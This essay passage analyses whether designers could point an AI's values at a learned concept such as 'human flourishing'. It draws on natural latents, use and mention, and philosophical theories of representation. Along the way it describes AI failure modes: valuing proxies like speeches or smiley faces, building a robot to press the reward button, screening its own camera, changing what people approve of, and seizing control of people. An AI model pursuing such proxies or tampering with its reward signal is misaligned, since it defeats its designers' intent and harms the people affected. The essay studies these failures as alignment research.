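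There is also evidence from children, who can learn a word from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and David Lorell consider what this would require if a word could mean any yes-or-no property of the child's visual input. If that input were a million bits, there would be 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings. Picking out one would take 2^1,000,000 bits of evidence, so the child would need far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. The child must therefore have narrowed the possibilities down to a few before hearing the word.

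The most likely candidates for a new word's meaning are concepts the child already uses to make sense of things. If so, words attach to variables already in use, as the argument's first two premises require. The reasoning should also apply to Byrnes's AI if it too learns new words from a few examples. It is weaker for language models, which can read a word many thousands of times and so could learn a meaning that matches no concept they had already formed.

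Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one mind's concept must be available in another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but use different latent variables to do so. Each of their latents accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

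mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Redundancy means that she could work out Λ from either part alone. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is natural over two well-separated regions of the gas. Both regions have the same temperature, and once Alice knows it, she can learn nothing more about one region from the exact positions of the molecules in the other.

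If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could calculate hers. This is because X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂ once Bob's latent is known. Alice's latent can be calculated from X₁ alone or X₂ alone, so it is part of the information the two share, and Bob's latent must contain it.

No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more from it about X₂. Alice's latent can then be a function of Bob's only if she can determine it from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice must be able to determine her latent from either variable, which means it has to be redundant. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the two conditions hold approximately.

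Wentworth and Lorell tried the idea on a small scale in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, using measurements of about 150 iris flowers. They twice ran a program that sorts the flowers into clusters, using a different starting point each time. Each run's cluster labels carried about 1.57 bits of information. Knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other, so the two runs had found nearly the same clusters. Wentworth and Lorell admit that cluster labels are far too simple to stand for the meanings of most words.

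The theorem is less helpful for "human flourishing". Nobody can tell whether a person is flourishing from their smile alone or their salary alone, so the concept isn't redundant over those parts of a life, though it might be over others. Without redundancy, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the AI has the concept, although the AI might still have it. Even where the guarantee holds, it may not give Byrnes the single unit he needs. For example, Bob could keep a list of what every molecule in one region is doing. The list would determine the temperature, but Bob would have no separate variable for the word "temperature" to activate.

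Wentworth and Lorell also point out that neural networks seem to develop concepts people can recognise, and that different networks largely converge on common representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates several claims that such evidence might support. Networks trained on different languages and media may share structure, the amount they share may be growing, and the shared structure may represent the world accurately. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes the bolder claim that this structure represents the fundamental structure of reality. The argument from language depends on a different claim, that the AI shares structure with people. Networks might share structure with each other only because they learn from the same photographs and websites.

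### Selecting a goal from what the AI knows

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who finds Byrnes's plan unusually promising, makes a more practical case. He calls the approach "goals selected from learned knowledge". It includes both Byrnes's plan and stating a goal in plain language to an agent built on a language model. It also includes Wentworth's own proposal to find the process an AI uses to search for plans and aim that process at one of the AI's concepts.

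Herd asks how someone might teach an alien what "kindness" means. They could show it many instances of people helping each other and animals, but the alien might settle on a related but wrong concept, such as charity, which it looks down on. If they could read the alien's mind, they could wait until it thought about kindness and say "that!" If the alien knew some English, they could use the word and then many more to clarify what they meant.

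He compares the examples to ordinary reinforcement learning, where designers hope that rewarding enough cases will produce the right goal. Reward gives an AI a single number for how well things went. Learning by prediction corrects it on every detail of what happened, so it should end up with richer and more accurate concepts. Choosing among those concepts gives designers a better starting point than trying to build a goal out of rewards.

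This is a good reason to prefer selecting a goal to rewarding one, but it doesn't establish that the selection will be accurate. Herd's summary of the plans describes the AI's goal as "(its understanding of) human flourishing". The words in brackets matter because, as he accepts, the AI's understanding might differ from people's and might change as the network keeps learning. He wouldn't trust current language models to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but he thinks they adequately understand the goal of making sure a particular team can shut them down for adjustments. He would rather start with a goal like that.

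### Concepts that depend on the mind

Byrnes doubts that natural abstraction covers as much as Wentworth hopes, even though his own plan would benefit if it did. He suspects that many human concepts can only be described well as whatever a human brain's learning algorithm produces. For example, "behind" implies someone looking at a scene from a particular place, and "salient" implies a mind that attends to some things and ignores others. "Contaminate" implies preferences, since sugar contaminates tea only for someone who wanted it unsweetened. "Butterfingers" makes sense only to someone who can follow the comparison.

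Wentworth thought that "behind" might require vision but probably didn't require a human brain. He had given a similar answer when Byrnes doubted that anyone could define "daytime" or "honesty" in terms of objects in space. Light readings from many places in the same area rise and fall together, so "daytime" is redundant in the way his theory requires. But he largely accepted the objection for words that carry values. He wrote that an alien might form such concepts to understand people, but would probably have to model much of how human brains learn.

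In June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticized work on natural latents for repeatedly using examples like gases, dogs and teacups, and very rarely dealing with concepts like friendship or goodness. In the comments, Byrnes put "flourishing" in the same category as "pest", "roadblock" and "honesty". To describe something with one of these words is partly to judge whether it is good or bad.

An AI could predict that a gardener will call a rabbit a pest, and that a child who keeps it as a pet will not, without itself objecting to the rabbit. Its concept of a pest would be something like "animal that this person wants rid of". Similarly, its concept of flourishing might be "the kind of life that people approve of". That would be enough to follow any conversation about flourishing, but it would be a poor thing to value, because an AI could make more lives fit it by changing what people approve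 of, without changing how they live.

A commenter on *The Plan* raised a similar worry that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be more natural concepts for humans than for AIs. Another commenter replied that giving an AI a more human-like mind would make it more likely to have these concepts, but wouldn't make them easier to point at. Wentworth's reply to Ngo applies here too.

Measurements of current models give the worry some support. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), networks trained on pictures and text often matched people's colour choices for words like "banana" and "pumpkin", but differed from them for "danger" and "hope". This is weak evidence, because the colour of hope is mostly a convention, and an AI could get it wrong while understanding hope quite well.

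Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested abstract words more thoroughly in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave 21 language models abstract nouns and asked for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind, as psychologists had done with people. They sorted the answers into four categories (the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations) and compared how often models and people used each category for each of 293 nouns. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less often. They also resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

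Direct questions produced a very different result. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked how strongly 751 nouns related to things like emotion, morality and colour, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't bring it up the way people do when they see only the word. A model that answers "justice" with "law" and "court" might still tell a just decision from an unjust one, but designers who record what a word calls up would mostly be recording associations like "law" and "court".

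### How far understanding helps

For everyday words, it is reasonable to accept that an AI which understands people has the concept and reasons with it, as a robot does when it finds the right butter. For "human flourishing", the AI very probably has some variable, because it can't deal well with people without knowing what they consider a good life. It is much less certain that the AI would use this variable to work out how someone's life is going, and not only to predict what they will say about it. Natural abstraction is a reason to hope that it would, but the theorems apply far better to gases than to concepts like human flourishing.

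An AI's understanding of language does not show that words activate the concept selectively, and may even be evidence that they don't. The better an AI understands people, the more it will consider when it hears a politician's speech about human flourishing, such as whom the speaker hopes to impress and whether an election is coming.

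## The word, the talk, the topic and the thing

When an AI hears a politician promise "human flourishing", the activity in its network may represent at least six different things. They are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together, but an AI that valued one would behave very differently from an AI that valued another.

| What the pattern represents | When it is active | What an AI that valued it would try to bring about |
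|---|---|---|
| The word form | The AI hears or reads "human flourishing" | The phrase on a loop, or printed on every wall |
| Talk | Someone says the phrase | People saying it as often as possible |
| A video of talk | A screen shows someone saying it | Recordings of people saying it, whether or not any people are left |
| The topic | A text, conversation or thought concerns how well people live | Essays, conferences and news about flourishing, or about the lack of it |
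| Typical signs | The AI sees smiles, picnics and healthy faces, or pictures of them | Smiling faces and photographs of smiling faces |
| The thing obtaining | The AI believes that people are flourishing | People who flourish, even if nobody mentions it |

The topic may be the most deceptive of these. An AI that valued the topic of human flourishing would bring it up in every conversation and might found an institute to study it. Designers who tested the AI mainly by talking to it would probably be very pleased. But the AI would have no particular reason to prevent a famine, because a famine provides at least as much to discuss as a good harvest.

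A pattern can also represent several of these at once. In the earlier invented example, clips of people saying the phrase gave the designers a direction with weights of 0.7 for the shared concept (C), 1.0 for the word form (W) and 0.4 for the presence of a speaker (S), so a loudspeaker beat real help. Thoughtful speeches do better still, because they also make the AI think about flourishing. Suppose a plan for endless speeches activates C at 0.8 and both W and S at 1, while a plan that helps people in silence activates only C, at 1:

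endless speeches: 0.7 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.96

silent help: 0.7 × 1 = 0.70

This AI would give a plan to help people and make speeches a score of 2.10, the highest of the three. But the help adds only 0.14 to the score for speeches alone, so the AI would probably stop helping as soon as it interfered with the speeches. The designers could try to correct the direction by shrinking the weights of W and S. If they shrank both in the same proportion, they would have to remove more than 90 per cent of each before silent help scored higher than the speeches.

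### Use and mention

Philosophers of language address part of this confusion by distinguishing between using a word and mentioning it. "Jim went to Paris" *uses* the name "Jim" to talk about a person, while "'Jim' has three letters" *mentions* the name to talk about the name itself. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), which adds that philosophers often treat confusing the two as a grave mistake but disagree about exactly how to define the difference.

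Swapping in a synonym often shows whether a sentence is about a word or only uses it. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" becomes false if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", but "my neighbour is a bachelor" stays true. Similarly, an AI that valued the phrase "human flourishing" would care if people said "people living well" instead, while an AI that valued the thing itself wouldn't.

In writing, quotation marks usually indicate a mention. Speech has no obvious equivalent, so someone can say "My name is Donald" without any signal that "Donald" stands for a name and not a man. Byrnes's AI would learn the phrase largely from speech. "Flourishing" would sound the same whether a lecturer was explaining that it translates a word in Aristotle or a nurse was using it to describe how well a patient was doing.

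People also use and mention words at the same time. Someone who writes that Quine said quotation "has a certain anomalous feature" reports both what the philosopher W. V. Quine thought and the words he chose. Newspapers do this constantly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A designer who wanted only clips in which speakers used the phrase would have to decide whether to include a clip of a newsreader saying that the minister's budget "puts human flourishing first".

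Mentions of a word seem likely to activate C as well as W, since someone who reads that "flourishing" has eleven letters probably thinks of flourishing for a moment. So the clips with mentions would not give the designers a pure sample of W to subtract. They would if minds treated quotation according to a view Quine once described, on which a quoted word is no more a working part of its sentence than "cat" is of "cattle".

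Most of the problem would remain even if every clip used the phrase rather than mentioning it. A politician who says "we will deliver human flourishing" is using the phrase, but the AI still witnesses only a speech. The AI can tell from the words what the speech is about, but not whether anyone is flourishing.

### An active concept is not yet a goal

Even if the designers remove W and S completely and give a high value to C alone, the speeches still score 80 per cent as high as real help, because nobody can follow a speech about flourishing without thinking about flourishing. Worse, the thoughts "everyone is flourishing" and "no one is flourishing" might both activate C at full strength, since the AI needs the concept to understand either one. A value function that responds only to how active the concept is would then score both thoughts equally.

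Byrnes recognizes that it is a little odd to value a concept. It makes sense to call an action good, because someone can do it, or to call a state of the world good, because someone can try to bring it about. The concept of the moon is neither an action nor a state of the world. He thinks that people value concepts anyway, because the brain's learning algorithm works that way, and that a future AGI plausibly would too.

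What the designers want is closer to this:

score(plan) = v × P(people flourish | plan)

Here v is the value of flourishing, and P is the AI's probability that people will flourish if it carries out the plan. A plan after which no one flourishes scores 0, however much the AI thinks about flourishing while considering it. In Byrnes's additive model, the concept's weight in the thought replaces P. That weight depends on attention, so an AI could increase it by thinking harder about flourishing while doing nothing for anyone.

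For cases of destruction, Byrnes has his tentative two-step account of the supervillain and the moon. He connects it loosely with temporal-difference learning, a method in which a learner compares its estimate of how good things are with its estimate a moment earlier. If no reward arrives in between and the learner doesn't discount the future, the comparison is simply

change = V(after) − V(before)

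where V is the estimate. With the moon at 8, as in the earlier example, blowing it up gives 0 − 8 = −8, so the moon-lover hates the idea. The simplest version would be that a thought in which nothing changes gets the concept's own value, and a thought in two steps gets the change.

This version handles "a famine will end human flourishing" well, but negation in general is harder. "No one is flourishing" describes no change. The rule could still score it negatively if the AI understood the sentence by imagining people flourishing and then removing the flourishing. But then "no one is flourishing on Mars" would score as badly as the famine, even though nobody lives there. "The vaccine stopped the plague from destroying human flourishing" might take the AI three steps to understand, with flourishing present, then absent, then present again. The total change would be zero, which seems too low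 for preventing that harm.

Fiction is a problem because the rule doesn't distinguish between imagined and real events. If the AI imagines a novel in which everyone flourishes, the thought gets a high score, and if a villain destroys the town, the score drops. This is psychologically plausible, since people grieve for characters in novels. But imagining a happy novel is much easier than providing a health service, so the AI needs some reason to prefer the health service. Byrnes suggests that teaching the AI to tell the real world from videos might require some training with a robot body, which could put its makers at a disadvantage against competitors who skipped it. Once the AI had learned the difference, its value function would also have to use it.

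The rule scores memories in the order the AI thinks of them, not the order in which the events happened. An AI that remembers a village before a flood and then after it gets a drop in score, as it should. But an AI that thinks about today's prosperity and then a medieval famine gets the same drop, although life has improved. It could also think about a past golden age with no drop. Since thoughts with positive valence tend to stay, this AI might spend much of its time remembering good periods in the past.

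People have minds of roughly the kind Byrnes describes, and they mostly keep these cases apart. Someone who loves the moon, for example, does not regard fond memories of it as a replacement. So a learning system can probably make these distinctions, and a brain-like AI might learn to make them too. But the two-step rule doesn't explain how, and designers who edited the value function directly might bypass whatever process lets people do it.

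Elsewhere, Byrnes imagines a detector for the thought "this plan will lead to human flourishing". This is much closer to a goal, because the detector would give a low score to a plan to cause a famine. The thought is also much harder to find with words, because people say "human flourishing" about plans that will work, about plans that will fail, and when they aren't discussing a plan. To train the detector properly, the labellers would have to mark the moments when the AI *expected* people to flourish, but they can see only the video it is watching.

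### Signs, pictures and the pointing finger

An older proposal relied on signs of happiness instead of words. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. What they learned would become the built-in values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI alignment, asked whether a machine with those values would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

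In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces. He was right, and current AI does this easily. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can tell two things apart and still put them in the same category. Suppose its training examples are three human smiles labelled as positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled as negative. A rule that counts a microscopic smiley face as a smile fits all of these examples, and so does a rule that excludes it. Getting the category of human smiles exactly right would not be enough either, since an AI that valued human smiles could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

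Yudkowsky mocked the hope that a simple word could convey everything its user wanted. Years later, a commenter pointed out that simple words now seem to work rather well, because language models classify cases as people would. This is a fair criticism of any claim that an AI couldn't learn the category, but it matters less for designers who have to find the category in the network, where the concept of happiness exists alongside concepts of smiles, photographs and people saying "happy".

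Pictures cause a similar worry. A commenter on Byrnes's work expected an AI to associate pictures of happy people with happiness, so an AI told to maximise happiness might cover the world with such pictures. The commenter preferred to make the AI represent the world as objects in three-dimensional space. The AI would then represent a photograph of a laughing child as a flat piece of paper, and nobody would have to teach it the difference between the photograph and a child. But such an AI probably wouldn't count a human mind running on a computer as a person unless someone programmed it to. Byrnes describes a more elaborate version of the worry, in which the AI replaces humanity with an endless game of *The Sims*. The game would match "human flourishing" poorly, but perhaps still better than anything the AI could achieve with real people.

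Designers have to use some sign to indicate what they mean, and the AI may learn the sign instead of what it stands for. In Yudkowsky's example, from Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an AI is supposed to put a strawberry on a pedestal. During training, one person puts various objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The designers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but the AI gets a record of when she pressed the button.

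Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, and the labeller makes eight mistakes. She mistakes seven plastic strawberries for real ones, and once she presses the button by accident while looking at a scarf. The concept "strawberry" then fits 992 of the cases, "whatever she takes for a strawberry" fits 999, and "whatever gets the button pressed" fits all 1,000. So the more precisely the AI fits the labels, the further it gets from the concept "strawberry". An AI that valued what the labeller believed could make a convincing plastic strawberry, and an AI that valued the button being pressed could build a robot to press it.

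The mistake might also appear late. An AI that knows about fruit but not about people can't form the concept of what a labeller believes, so it may settle on "strawberry" and pass every test. Once it learns some psychology, it can form the concept of what a labeller believes, which fits its training better.

When designers use words to locate a concept, the words themselves fit the data better than the concept does. For example, if designers sort clips by whether someone says "human flourishing", the sound of the phrase predicts the sorting perfectly. Flourishing itself predicts it badly, because most people who are flourishing don't mention it, and speakers often bring the subject up because something has gone wrong.

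But Byrnes's plan has one advantage over the strawberry experiment. His AI would learn about strawberries in order to predict them, before anyone pressed a button, so the labeller's mistakes shouldn't become part of the concept. The right concept would be somewhere in the world model, though the designers might pick another one or a mixture. A detector trained on labels has less protection, because it can also draw on concepts about the labeller.

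Yudkowsky considers several remedies. The AI could stay very close to its training examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could also ask whether people meant strawberries or things that people take for strawberries. It would have to ask in words or describe the cases, because a real experiment would mislead it. If the AI made a convincing enough plastic strawberry, people would press the button, which would look like evidence that plastic strawberries count.

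Designers could also forbid the learned concept from including anything about the labeller. But a sufficiently complicated description of an object's colour and texture could amount to a description of what would fool the labeller, without mentioning her. Designers might prevent this by limiting how complicated the concept can become. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is hopeless, but he expects the pressure towards the better-fitting concept to return as the AI becomes more capable.

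*Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* suggests that an AI could use examples more as people do, by treating each one as an attempt to point at something and looking for what the person is pointing at. An AI that understands conversation must already do something like this to work out what "that one over there" means. The approach is promising if the AI itself interprets the example and acts on its interpretation. It is less helpful for someone editing a value function from a recording, because an AI that understands pointing represents both the pointing and the thing pointed at, and the recording will contain both.

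The AI's own senses create the same difficulty. Yudkowsky (2016) asks how an AI that is shown healthy patients comes to have a goal about the patients, when all it receives is a pattern of pixels from a webcam. An AI that valued the pattern could put a screen in front of its camera to get it. As a first step, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes building a simple learner that can fake its own sensory data but still pursues the real object.

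### From "people deceive" to "I deceive"

Human flourishing has the advantage that an AI can value it without thinking about itself, since it doesn't matter who brings it about. Honesty is different, because designers mainly want the AI itself to be honest.

Suppose the AI watches a video in which Alice deceives Bob, and a narrator calls this "deception". The designers find the pattern that goes with the word and give it a very low value. They may now have an AI that hates deception by anyone. Byrnes says he would be pleased for someone who told him their AGI disliked being deceptive. If they said it disliked *people* being deceptive, he would want them to shut it off before it escaped and killed everyone. People deceive each other every day, and a powerful AI that hated this would have a reason to control them. It might even lie to do so, if that would prevent many more lies.

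The *first-person problem*, as Byrnes calls it, is how to turn examples of what other people do into preferences about what the AI itself does. He wants the first systems to care more about their own wrongdoing than about wrongdoing in general, because he expects such an AI to be cautious and to do nothing when in doubt. Most people already think about responsibility this way, and would blame someone who built a robot to rob a bank even though the robot carried out the robbery. Some might instead prefer an AI that cared only about results, regardless of who caused them.

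He describes a possible solution in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last part of a series on how people picture their own minds. If the AI pictures itself roughly as most people do, it might represent a video of Alice helping Bob with a structure like "X helps Y", where X is Alice and Y is Bob. The designers could find that structure, replace Alice with the AI and Bob with its supervisor, and give the result a high value.

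The word "help" might lead the designers to the structure, but they would also have to find out how the AI fills in X and Y and which part of the model represents the AI itself. Telling the AI "you are helping me" wouldn't be enough, because the recording would capture the AI listening to someone say that. Byrnes thinks a lot could still go wrong, and by January 2026 he had little hope that his idea would work.

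The alternative is to let the AI act and have people label what it does. This gives the designers first-person examples, but some of the actions might be dangerous. The labels also can't separate "I said something dishonest" from "I got caught saying something dishonest", since the labellers can mark only the lies they notice. One commenter suggested that an AI called Joe be shown labelled videos of Joe, and then try to get people who watched Joe to say that he was being honest. That would connect the examples to the AI itself, but the AI would again be aiming at what people call honest, and people also call a skilled liar honest.

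Human brains seem able to generalize from other people to oneself. In Byrnes's example, someone notices that everyone in their friend group is wearing green lipstick, and soon they want to wear it too. This happens without anyone finding the representation of "I" in that person's brain and putting it in place of the representation of their friends.

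## What makes an internal state stand for the thing

Suppose Byrnes's programmers have isolated one pattern of activity in the AI and call it F. F occurs when the AI watches people living well and when it hears someone say "human flourishing". With more recordings, the programmers would learn more about when F occurs, but they would still need to know which of those occasions determine what F represents. Philosophers of mind have argued about this since the 1970s, often using dogs as the example.

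### Whatever triggers it

The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Smoke means fire because fires cause smoke, and on this view a pattern in the brain means *dog* because dogs cause it. Causes seem to matter more than resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

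Things other than dogs might also trigger the dog pattern, such as a fox on a dark night, LSD, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" The simple theory then implies that the pattern means "dog, or fox in bad light, or question about Fido". The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction joins alternatives with "or"). By the same reasoning, F would mean "flourishing or talk of it". An AI that valued flourishing-or-talk would be satisfied with talk alone, which is much easier to produce than flourishing.

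The simple theory also makes mistakes impossible. If a staged picnic triggers F, then staged picnics are among the things F means, and the AI is right to apply F to them.

Not all of the odd causes can be set aside as errors. Someone who takes a fox for a dog has made an error, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in a note, someone who thinks of a dog on hearing the question about Fido has not. An AI that thinks of flourishing when a politician mentions it hasn't made one either. Counting only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a sober observer, doesn't help, because being asked a question is normal.

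Counting triggers can make things worse. Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that a state represents the kind of thing that triggers it most efficiently, meaning on the largest share of encounters. Suppose the AI comes across flourishing people 200 times and F becomes active 60 times, while it hears the phrase 50 times and F becomes active 49 times:

efficiency of flourishing = 60/200 = 0.30

efficiency of the phrase = 49/50 = 0.98

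Flourishing has triggered F more often than the phrase has, but F would mean the phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child who has seldom met a pig but often heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" Under Rupert's theory, the child's pig concept might mean the question. Rupert intended the theory only for natural kinds, such as animals and chemical substances, and flourishing probably isn't one. Still, the example shows why a designer can't simply choose the pattern's most dependable cause as its meaning.

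A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image triggers the pattern. The distality problem is to explain why the pattern means the dog and not the image. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving this together with the disjunction problem "the hard problem". Yudkowsky's question about the patients and the webcam raises the distality problem for an AI.

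### Fodor's reply

Fodor thought that one cause was more basic than the others. On his theory, a pattern means *dog* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the pattern.
2. Anything else that causes the pattern does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't depend on those other causes in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, whatever the order in which the connections arose.

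Foxes trigger the dog pattern only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still trigger it if foxes stopped. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a bell because they already salivated at food, even though salivating doesn't mean food.

Under the theory, F stands for flourishing, as the programmers want, if the phrase "human flourishing" triggers F only because flourishing does. That is plausible for an AI that can recognise a good life and has learned what people call it. But another AI might recognise a good life only by working out what people would say about it. In that AI, flourishing would trigger F only because what people say about it does, so F would stand for what people say.

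The main objection is that the dependence needs explaining. A pattern in a brain is a physical event, and it is hard to see why foxes could cause it only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the pattern means *dog* and people associate foxes with dogs, but that assumes the meaning the theory was supposed to explain. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa added that a well-placed electrode could trigger the pattern whether or not dogs could. Such electrodes are rare in people, but researchers do the equivalent in artificial networks every day. When Lindsey added the vector for a word to Claude's activity, the effect didn't depend on whether the model had encountered what the word refers to. Fodor's second condition may therefore fail for almost any pattern in a network that programmers can edit.

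### What the pattern is for

A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure. It can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and what it measures depends on its function. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan applied this idea to minds. On their theories, a pattern represents dogs if its function is to register dogs, even if foxes and questions sometimes activate it.

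Dretske held that a pattern can acquire its function through learning. A teacher trains someone until the pattern responds to real dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. After that, a response to a fox counts as an error. Fodor objected that a fox seen at dusk the day before training ended would have triggered the pattern too. The training therefore fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog", and only the teacher's intention favours "dog". It is also hard to say when learning ends, and Byrnes's AI would never stop learning. Designers who train a detector on labelled videos are in the teacher's position. They intend it to detect flourishing, but it has also learned the sound of the phrase, and their intention doesn't change that.

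Millikan's theory uses natural selection to explain what an internal state represents. If some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze, those rabbits survive more often and the neurons spread. On this theory, the neurons represent dogs. Fodor replied that they might equally well represent things that look like dogs, since freezing at those would have saved the same rabbits. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that the rabbits survived because they avoided dogs, since mere look-alikes don't eat rabbits. Critics then asked why the neurons shouldn't mean "predator" instead.

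For an AI, training takes the place of evolution, so F's function depends on what made it useful during training. F may have helped the AI predict the next sentence of a speech, where success depended on what speakers were saying, or predict which patients would recover or which families would break up, where success depended on how people were doing. It probably helped with both, so its function may be as mixed as its causes. But designers can act on this theory in a way they can't act on Fodor's, by giving the AI more tasks in which success depends on people's actual condition and fewer in which it only has to predict what they will say.

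Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment illustrates an odd consequence of theories based on history. Swampman comes into existence by chance and is physically identical to an ordinary person. He talks and acts as that person would, but these theories imply that his thoughts are about nothing because he has no history of learning or selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses how this problem applies to artificial networks and finds a useful response in the work of Nicholas Shea, who relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements. The problem matters in practice for Byrnes's programmers because two networks with the same weights might represent different things if they were trained differently. The programmers couldn't detect the difference by inspecting the weights or by watching the two AIs, which would behave identically from then on.

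Present use is easier to study than past function. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a state's *information*, which concerns what brings it about, from its *use*, which concerns the processing and behaviour it drives. The programmers can learn about F's information by recording it while someone talks. To learn about its use, they have to change F and see what follows, as researchers did when they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven. Defining representation by use creates a difficulty for Byrnes's plan, because editing the value function gives F a new use. Before the edit, the AI mostly uses F to understand and predict things, and afterwards it uses F to choose what to do. If it then starts organising speeches, a use theorist could say that F now represents speeches, but by then the AI is already acting on F.

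### Reference from outside the head

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the person on Earth was referring to H₂O and the double to XYZ.

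In Kripke's account of names, someone names a person or thing, and others learn the name and pass it on. Each speaker refers to the original bearer through this chain, even if much of what they believe about the bearer is false. For example, many people have heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. The credit probably belongs to Richard Dedekind. If so, people who say "Peano discovered them" are still talking about Peano, but what they say is false.

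Tyler Burge extended the argument to general words in 1979. In his example, a patient tells a doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some private notion. If he had lived among people who used "arthritis" more broadly, the same words and the same brain state might have expressed a true belief. The content of his thought depended on the experts he deferred to.

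By these arguments, an AI that learned the phrase "human flourishing" from people could refer to what they refer to, even if its own idea of a good life were poor. But flourishing has no hidden chemical structure that settles which lives count, and the experts don't agree either. A doctor, an economist and a scholar of Aristotle might judge the same life quite differently, so an AI that deferred to experts would first have to choose among them.

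A more serious limit is that Byrnes's value function responds to how active F is, and the history that fixes F's referent makes no difference to that activity. Putnam's doubles would make the same choices about the liquids in front of them, because they are alike inside. Likewise, an AI could refer to flourishing every time it used the phrase and still give the loudspeaker plan a higher score than real help. Externalism, as philosophers call this family of views, could show that the designers have found a pattern that refers to the right thing, but not that the AI will pursue that thing.

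### Whether text carries reference

Byrnes's AI would have a camera, or at least videos, but much of what it knew about flourishing would come from what people say. Large language models trained only on text are the extreme case. Harnad's dictionary example illustrates what he called the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a system's symbols could mean something in themselves and not only to the people who read them. He proposed connecting the symbols to the senses.

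Externalists reply that text already comes with connections to the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that a model's input consists of words with a history of use, so its output may refer even if the model has no access to that history. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this even to very crude programs. A program that chooses each word by looking at the previous thousand will mostly copy long passages, and the copies refer to whatever the originals referred to. But a program that picks each word without looking at its neighbours might print "human" and then "flourishing" when nothing in the source text had joined the two words into one expression.

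This argument doesn't give Byrnes everything he needs. A book about Napoleon also refers to him, but it has no internal state that anyone could make it value. Rhee (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a chain of speakers may explain how a word stays connected to its referent, but not how a network selects and combines what it has learned about that referent.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a vector inside a language model could be about anything beyond language. They require that the vector carry information about something in the world, and that training selected it because it carries that information. The information may arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and a language model learns about it in a similar way.

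The second requirement is harder to meet, because a language model first learns only to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, it has the function of carrying information about uranium. In a 2026 summary of their article, they add more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in some cases. For example, a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board position, because the position determines which moves are legal.

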